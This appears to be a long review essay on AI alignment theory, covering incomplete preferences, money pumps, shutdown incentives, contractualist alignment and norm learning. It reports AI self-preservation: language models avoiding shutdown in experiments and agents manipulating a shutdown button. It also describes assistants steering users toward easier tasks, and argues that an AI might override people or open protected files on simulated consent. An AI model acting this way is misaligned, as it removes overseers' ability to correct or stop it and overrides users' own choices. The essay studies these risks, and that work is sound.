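A utility function fitted to the parent's choice would rank B higher without giving the reason, and an assistant would need the reason to predict the parent's view of a third country. However, the observer now has three stages to infer, and Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour couldn't separate even two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and suggest taking approximate meanings of words like "helpful" from language models. They offer the framework as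 a research proposal and don't test whether it predicts choices better than a utility function.

### The money pump

Advanced AI systems might conform to expected utility theory even if people don't. Many alignment researchers have expected this, because an agent that violates the theory's axioms seems open to exploitation. The relevant axiom here is completeness, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two options.

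The argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose an agent holds A and has a gap between A and B. A trader offers B for A, and the agent accepts because it doesn't prefer A. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent accepts again because it has a gap there too. The agent now holds something worse than the A it started with, and the trader can repeat the process.

As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that a simple rule prevents the loss: the agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent swaps A for B, it turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent then refuses to trade B for A-minus. Sami Petersen later developed a more general rule for sequences of choices, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

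The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that started with B may accept A-minus, while one that gave up A to get B must refuse it. Johan Gustafsson, who gives the most extensive money-pump defence of the axioms, relies on a principle that rules out this dependence. One argument for the principle is that A is gone either way, so refusing A-minus won't bring it back. But someone who has turned down a job has an ordinary reason not to take the same job later at lower pay, at least if they can see both offers coming. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Thornley and Petersen and conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness. Thornley's own argument is narrower and concerns how advanced AI agents will behave.

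Other alignment researchers have replied in a forum post that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them. They treat the agent as a committee of subagents, each of which can veto a change. In the emigrant's case, one member represents freedom and the other security. Suppose the agent will receive one of two equally likely offers. One adds 5 points of security and removes 1 point of freedom, and the other does the reverse. If the members wait for the offer before deciding, one of them always vetoes it, but if they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2 points. With enough agreements like this, the committee behaves as though it had a fixed exchange rate between freedom and security, which amounts to a complete preference.

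Zhi-Xuan answered in the comments that such trades are possible only under certain conditions, and described a case in which the members couldn't make one. When the preprint came out in 2024, a critic raised a version of the objection that relied on the agent assigning probabilities to its own future choices. Zhi-Xuan rejected that assumption and said the agent could plan ahead for one of the acceptable outcomes. The critic replied that an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it acts just like one with complete preferences.

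The money pump therefore doesn't force an agent to complete its preferences, but the committee argument gives some agents a reason to. That reason is strongest for agents that expect many offers and can bind themselves in advance, and a capable AI system might well be one of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have further objections to expected utility theory that don't depend on completeness. For many utility functions, finding the choices that maximise them would take an infeasible amount of computation. The theory also predicts little by itself, since even a program that does nothing maximises some utility function. And under the theory, an agent is rational as long as its choices fit its preferences, even if it consistently prefers cruelty.

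### Preferences confined to a context

If gaps are rationally permissible, designers could build them in on purpose. Suppose an assistant earns reward for whatever task its user sets, and its designers have it maximise the total across tasks. An easy context gives a reward of 1 per step and a hard one gives 0.2, so ten steps earn 10 or 2. The assistant gains by steering its user towards the easy context. Even if persuasion took seven unrewarded steps, the remaining three would earn 3, which is more than the 2 from staying in the hard context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. Shutdown is an extreme case, in which the new context never gives any reward.

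They propose preferences that are complete only within a fixed schedule of contexts. If the schedule is ten hard steps, the assistant prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1.5 and works toward the higher total. But it has no preference between a total of 2 on the hard schedule and 10 on an easy one, so the larger number gives it no reason to steer the user toward the easy schedule.

The critic from the 2024 exchange also described a case where an agent with such gaps would still manipulate a shutdown button. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of good luck and a 10 per cent chance of bad luck, and finds out which it has before it can press the button. It prefers running with good luck to running with bad luck, but has a gap between each of those and being shut down. The table shows two policies it could choose in advance.

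| Policy | Runs with good luck | Runs with bad luck | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button at random half the time | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Always press after bad luck, and 44.4% of the time after good luck | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The second policy is better by the agent's own preferences and leaves the overall chance of shutdown unchanged, but it has the agent using the button for its own ends. Similarly, an assistant could keep its overall mix of tasks constant while steering each user to whichever task it expected to do well. Zhi-Xuan replied that Thornley had discussed such cases under the name "managing the news" and acknowledged them as a limitation. This objection is the most damaging to the proposal because it shows that the unwanted incentive can return even when the agent has no preference between contexts.

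Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it "remains unclear how to perform such engineering at scale", and that Thornley's training method for shutdown may not work when the context changes. The method has since worked in small worlds. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button delays shutdown. They rewarded the agents both for collecting coins efficiently in whatever time they had and for making short and long runs equally likely. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

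Thorstad objects that this makes the trained agents less useful. In his example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while the trained agent presses it only half the time, and would do so however many coins the longer run offered. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. An assistant with gaps between contexts might have a similar fault. It would have no reason to tell users that a different question would serve them better, or to avoid steering them at random.

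According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most existing AI systems don't need this design because they already work as tools. A route planner stops when it finds an answer, and has no representation of itself that would let it try to keep running. They consider general-purpose assistants different, and later tests support the distinction. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When told to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions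 caused much of it, rather than a settled preference for staying on.

### How preferentist is the field?

These criticisms matter less if few alignment researchers hold the views they criticise. The best available figures are in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which covers 94 papers. Of these, 79 per cent never define values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent use some form of utility maximisation. Only 9 per cent base values on principles.

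The reviewers chose papers in a way that makes high figures likely. They started from four influential papers, including the ones that established RLHF for language models, and collected 576 later papers that cited them. They then ranked these by citations and kept 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Papers that cite work on training with preferences will tend to use preferences, and the reviewers say the 87 per cent is unsurprising because RLHF maximises a reward by design. The 79 per cent is also less certain than it looks, because pairs of reviewers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values. That is a score of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

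Developers can also use preferences to train a system without accepting the theory that values are preferences. In its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the four starting papers, OpenAI describes its method as aligning GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that use of preferences in narrow settings, including learned rewards for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

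## What should AI be aligned with instead, and who decides?

A shopping assistant can treat its user's preferences as fixed because the job ends when the groceries arrive, but the preferences of someone who uses an assistant for ten years will change, partly through the assistant's influence. The assistant will also affect other people, who may want something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address these problems in the second half of their paper, where they reject the third and fourth preferentist theses.

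### Preferences that move

Some changes in preference are easy to accommodate. If a user stops liking a restaurant after reading about its hygiene record, the assistant could have aimed from the start at what the user would want if they knew the facts. With a model of how people plan, it could also estimate what they would want after thinking for longer.

Preferences can also change without anyone becoming better informed. People drift away from old interests, or get used to bad circumstances and stop wanting what they can't have. In an invented example, a user rates an evening with friends at 6 and an evening of online videos at 3, but after a month of cleverly chosen videos the ratings would be 4 and 9. An assistant that maximises satisfaction at the end of the month would score higher by getting the user hooked. One that goes by today's ratings would gain nothing from that, but it would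 also pass over a painting class that the user rates at 2 today and would come to love. Adding up the ratings over time requires deciding how much weight to give the user's present and future selves, which the ratings don't settle.

Other people shape preferences too. A parent wants their child to do well, and someone who grew up under an oppressive norm may sincerely want what the norm prescribes. Researchers can write a utility function that includes other people's utilities, but that function won't distinguish benign influences from harmful ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs some further standard to choose among candidate sets of preferences.

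### A standard for the job

They propose to align each AI system with a normative standard, a criterion for how a system in its role ought to behave. For a general-purpose assistant, the criterion is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant helping the emigrant who can't rank freedom against security would set out what each country offers and leave the decision to them. It wouldn't assume that a preference from one part of someone's life carries over to another. It would put a user's lasting values ahead of a passing request, try to talk an angry user out of hurting somebody, and refuse to do the harm itself. Learning what the user wants, perhaps with a system like CLIPS, is still only part of its job.

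The hardest case for the ideal of a good assistant is change in the user's values. A good assistant lets those values develop without manipulating them, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate change from illegitimate change. A preferentist could also say that "good assistant" just means the kind of assistant people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept those preferences as evidence about the standard but deny that they make it correct, since people can be wrong about what good help involves.

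They also argue that developers already work this way but don't describe it in these terms. Most of the people who rate answers for RLHF aren't the users who asked the questions. A rater gains nothing from a good answer to a stranger's tax question, and judges it instead by a criterion such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness. The reward function therefore estimates a role standard, but it also includes the raters' blind spots. If most raters don't notice a particular antisemitic trope, the system learns to treat it as harmless.

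OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is an explicit standard of this kind. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models are meant to serve what people value, and ordinarily to treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. This is close to the standard of a good assistant, and quite different from satisfying preferences as fully as possible. But OpenAI sets the firm boundaries on this behaviour without needing anyone else's agreement.

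In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Keeling object to the older formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that it gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that it is justified in the wrong way. The Model Spec is more detailed, but the objection about justification applies to any standard written by the company selling the product.

### Adding everyone up

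The traditional answer for groups is to satisfy everyone's combined preferences, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi from 1955 gives it mathematical support. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function $U_i$ represents them.
- The AI system's preferences obey the same axioms.
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.
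- If every person prefers one option to another, the AI system does too.

It follows that the system's utility function is a weighted sum of everyone else's, with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on person $i$. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone with an equal chance of being any of these people would weight them equally.

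Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss an AI system that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine readers each gain 1 from the copies and the author loses 5. With equal weights, the sum is 9 − 5 = +4, so the system may copy. If the author's weight is 2, the sum is 9 − 10 = −1, so it may not. Both results depend on the assumption that a reader's pleasure and an author's loss belong on one scale, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They also reject the assumption that a single number can represent the gains and losses of someone whose preferences are incomplete.

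Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF with many raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their rank instead of computing this sum. If the readers and the author rated two options, copying would win nine to one whether the author lost 5 or 500. The wording of the question also matters. Most readers would truthfully say that they'd enjoy the copied stories, but that isn't a judgement about whether the system should produce them.

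The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed instead to judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. The author loses 5 under a principle that permits free copying, while no reader forgoes more than 1 under one that forbids it. The readers' nine small complaints can't be added together, because no single person would bear the total loss. The author can therefore reasonably reject free copying, even though the gains and losses sum to +4.

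A utilitarian may well reach the same verdict by counting later effects. If the author stops writing and each reader misses a future story worth 1, the sum becomes 9 − 5 − 9 = −5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for such effects, suggesting that a veto for copyright holders might be a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. The two approaches still give different verdicts if the author would keep writing regardless.

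The paper's practical objections concern a single AI system that optimises the preferences of all humanity. Such a system would face the same computational problem as a central planner, no developer has an incentive to build something so impartial, and whoever controlled it would hold immense power. These are good reasons not to build it, but they don't refute the view that the sum of everyone's preferences measures what is good. Someone could accept that view and still want many separate systems that follow rules, because rules produce better results.

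### Standards that people could agree to

Zhi-Xuan described an alternative, contractualist alignment, in a 2022 talk. AI systems would follow standards that the people they affect had agreed to, or would agree to under fair conditions. The standards would differ by role. For instance, an energy grid should be fair to all citizens, and a personal assistant should protect its user's privacy. To show why one standard doesn't suit every use, Zhi-Xuan cited OpenAI's work on making GPT-3 less toxic, which overlooked screenwriters who need lines for a toxic character.

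Agreed rules are always incomplete, so Zhi-Xuan distinguished three levels of compliance. A system can follow the letter of a rule, follow its implied terms as well, or follow the principles behind the rule and help people revise it when it no longer serves them.

On one account in the 2024 paper, an agreement is fair only if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting point. In the copying case, suppose each reader pays the author a fee of 0.6, and payments transfer utility one for one. Each reader still gains 0.4, and the author receives 5.4, which covers the loss of 5 and leaves a gain of 0.4. This fee also maximises the product of everyone's gains, which is the criterion for choosing a deal in the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory.

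On the other account, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more sympathetic to, the developer must be able to justify the standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The two accounts can differ when no deal benefits everybody, since people might still accept a standard as fair if it compensates those it harms.

### Cheaper ways to reach an agreement

Negotiating with everyone affected is too slow for most decisions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a paper Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement by cheaper methods. A system could bring the people together, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simply apply a rule that an earlier negotiation produced. It would choose the method $m$ that maximises

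$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method reaches, $\Delta u_i$ is what person $i$ gains compared with no agreement, and $C$ measures the resources the method uses. A simulated negotiation is worth running when it is likely to improve on the rule's arrangement by enough to justify the resources it uses.

One of their examples is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On most nights the rule closely approximates what the neighbours would agree to, and it takes almost no effort to apply. But on New Year's Eve, someone invites all the affected neighbours to a party, and they all consent to it running late. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban, but an AI system that knew about the consent and the purpose of the ban could recommend an exception.

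Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. Following the usual rule was right in the easy half, while in the hard half everyone would benefit if the agent broke it, for example by opening a protected file on a shared drive when its owner couldn't be reached. Models prompted to follow rules used few words but did badly on the hard cases. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they scored almost perfectly on both halves but used the most words. Prompting them to choose between the two methods put both accuracy and the number of words in between, and the smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from this.

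The researchers wrote the cases and set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist solution as the standard, so it isn't surprising that simulated bargaining found those answers. The test shows that a short prompt can get models to spend more effort on unusual cases, but not that real file owners would have consented.

### Learning rules by watching

People seldom write down the rules they live by, so an AI system has to learn many of them from behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, adapted inverse planning to this task. Their simulated agents assume that other agents follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If an agent passes up something it would normally take, a norm may explain why.

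The agents live on a grid with apple orchards and a river. They gain 1 point for each apple and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and the appearance of a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The five norms in force in the main test included not picking apples on other agents' territory, not picking apples where few remain, farmers paying cleaners, and cleaners clearing the river once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

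A newcomer considers 68 possible norms and gives each a starting probability of 0.05. It updates each probability separately by Bayes' rule and obeys any norm that reaches 0.95. In an example with invented figures, agents walk past a neighbour's apple 90 per cent of the time if a norm forbids taking it and 30 per cent otherwise. Each time the newcomer sees an agent walk past, the odds that the norm exists triple, and after six sightings its probability is 0.97. If the newcomer then sees an agent take a neighbour's apple, the odds fall by a factor of seven and the probability drops to 0.85.

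The newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, and the researchers repeated this 13 times. The table shows how much of the rulebook the newcomer had learned when all five norms were in force.

| Share of the 300 steps | Share of the true norms learned | Share of the learned norms that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

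The newcomer found most of the true norms but also learned roughly twice as many others. Some of these overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean the river at 40 per cent dirt as well as at 30. Others were accidents. The river never got more than 55 per cent dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden then. It also failed to learn a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay. Its belief in that duty stayed at about 0.4 because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

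In the main comparison, total reward kept rising and few orchards dried up in groups with all five norms, while orchards dried up quickly in groups with none. The researchers contrast their 300 steps with the millions that earlier methods needed to learn norms by trial and error, but they didn't run those methods in this environment.

In another test, old agents died and novices replaced them. Agents passed on the rule against overpicking even when they lived only 50 steps. But they gradually forgot their duties to clean and pay, and lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this. One likely cause is that agents drew a new sample of norms to follow every ten steps and abandoned half-finished duties.

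Finally, three agents started with no norms and tried out possible rules while watching one another. They settled on common rules, but many were useless. In nearly half the runs, the rules included a ban on moving while facing east. An agent that sees others stand still infers a rule and obeys it, which gives the others more evidence for it.

The researchers didn't test whether the learned norms were fair. They gave the agents an internal penalty for breaking any norm the agents believed in, so agents in a world where cleaners worked unpaid could have learned that arrangement just as readily. They also didn't test people's norms, agents that prefer to cheat, or norms missing from the list of 68.

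### Who gets a say

In Zhi-Xuan's proposal, the people affected by an AI system judge which norms it should obey. These people may never agree, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can often follow the norms people would agree to, and that each group can run its own system if it hardly affects outsiders. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. That is plausible, but it doesn't help much with systems that could seriously harm others. For those, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer only "reason to hope" that the parties will at least settle on minimum safety standards.

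Even when people agree, the powerful may dictate the terms. The fee of 0.6 benefited everyone because the starting point was no copying. If copying is already under way, each reader starts with a gain of 1 and the author with a loss of 5. Readers then have no reason to pay, and the author would have to pay them 9 to prevent a loss of 5. No deal benefits everyone, so the copying continues for free. An AI company that acts before a deal is made can create this kind of starting point.

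Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer by requiring a fair starting point, but bargaining can't determine what that is. A June 2026 commentary on the psychological theory behind Levine and colleagues' proposal recommends a version centred on impartial deliberation instead. This would deal with the problem in principle, because an impartial person would not have to accept a party's ability to walk away as a reason.

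Fair deliberation also needs institutions to carry it out. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still cause harm if the operator's goals are bad for others. They trace how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for the recommender system, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market. Regulation can correct this, but it takes years or decades.

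Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to share "thick models of value", structured descriptions that record why people value something and distinguish values from addictions. They classify an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec as plain text without this structure, and say developers have to patch it whenever a vague principle fails in a new situation. OpenAI's latest revision partly answers this criticism, since the company is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles, but it doesn't change who writes them. Edelman and colleagues concede that their alternative is still mostly theoretical.

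Animals, future generations and people with nothing to trade can't bargain. Another of the 2026 commentaries discusses the first two. If fairness means mutual benefit, it is hard to see what protects them, because nobody needs their cooperation. A standard of justifiability protects them better, at least for people who will one day exist, since Scanlon counts their interests. An AI system can also simulate an absent party, but somebody has to decide whom to include and what they would ask for.

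A norm may also be unjust even if most people follow it. In the discussion of the 2022 talk, Zhi-Xuan said that the standard is what society would agree to after free discussion as equals, not what it does now. AI systems could point out conflicts between norms and suggest changes, leaving the decision to people. One reader objected that people who still disagree need some way to decide. Majority rule could let 60 per cent of the public exploit the other 40, while requiring unanimity would never produce a norm. Appealing to an ideal discussion doesn't settle which procedure real people should use. Another reader worried that human norms might fail when AI systems follow them. Rules on lobbying, for example, are designed for lobbyists with human powers of persuasion. Zhi-Xuan thought existing rules and extensions of them would be enough while AI mainly helped people with existing tasks, but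 agreed that a sharp shift to an automated economy would make this a serious problem.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, raises the more alarming possibility that an AI system following contractualist principles could conclude that having children is wrong. On most contractualist views, it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without their consent. Every child will suffer some serious harm and can't consent to being born, whereas people who never exist have no complaint. If the system aimed to minimise the wrongs it expected to commit itself, it might disable or kill humans before they could use it to help create many more people. A more cautious system might merely persuade people to stop having children.

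Even if nobody would agree to a principle that leads to extinction, the test is whether people could *reasonably* reject it, and D'Alessandro points out that a system certain of its principles could dismiss their objections as irrational. His argument concerns a system that applies a moral theory to almost everything it does, whereas Zhi-Xuan's proposal gives each system a limited role. In the 2022 discussion, Zhi-Xuan also suggested that systems should generally get approval from the relevant human body before revising a rule or acting on a new one.

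That safeguard works if the system recognises that it is making a new rule. The agent that opens a colleague's protected file may believe it is only applying the old rule, since it has simulated the owner's consent. The more a system relies on agreements it has worked out for itself, the more it resembles the system D'Alessandro describes. It would be safer to wait for the owner to reply if people couldn't undo the decision.
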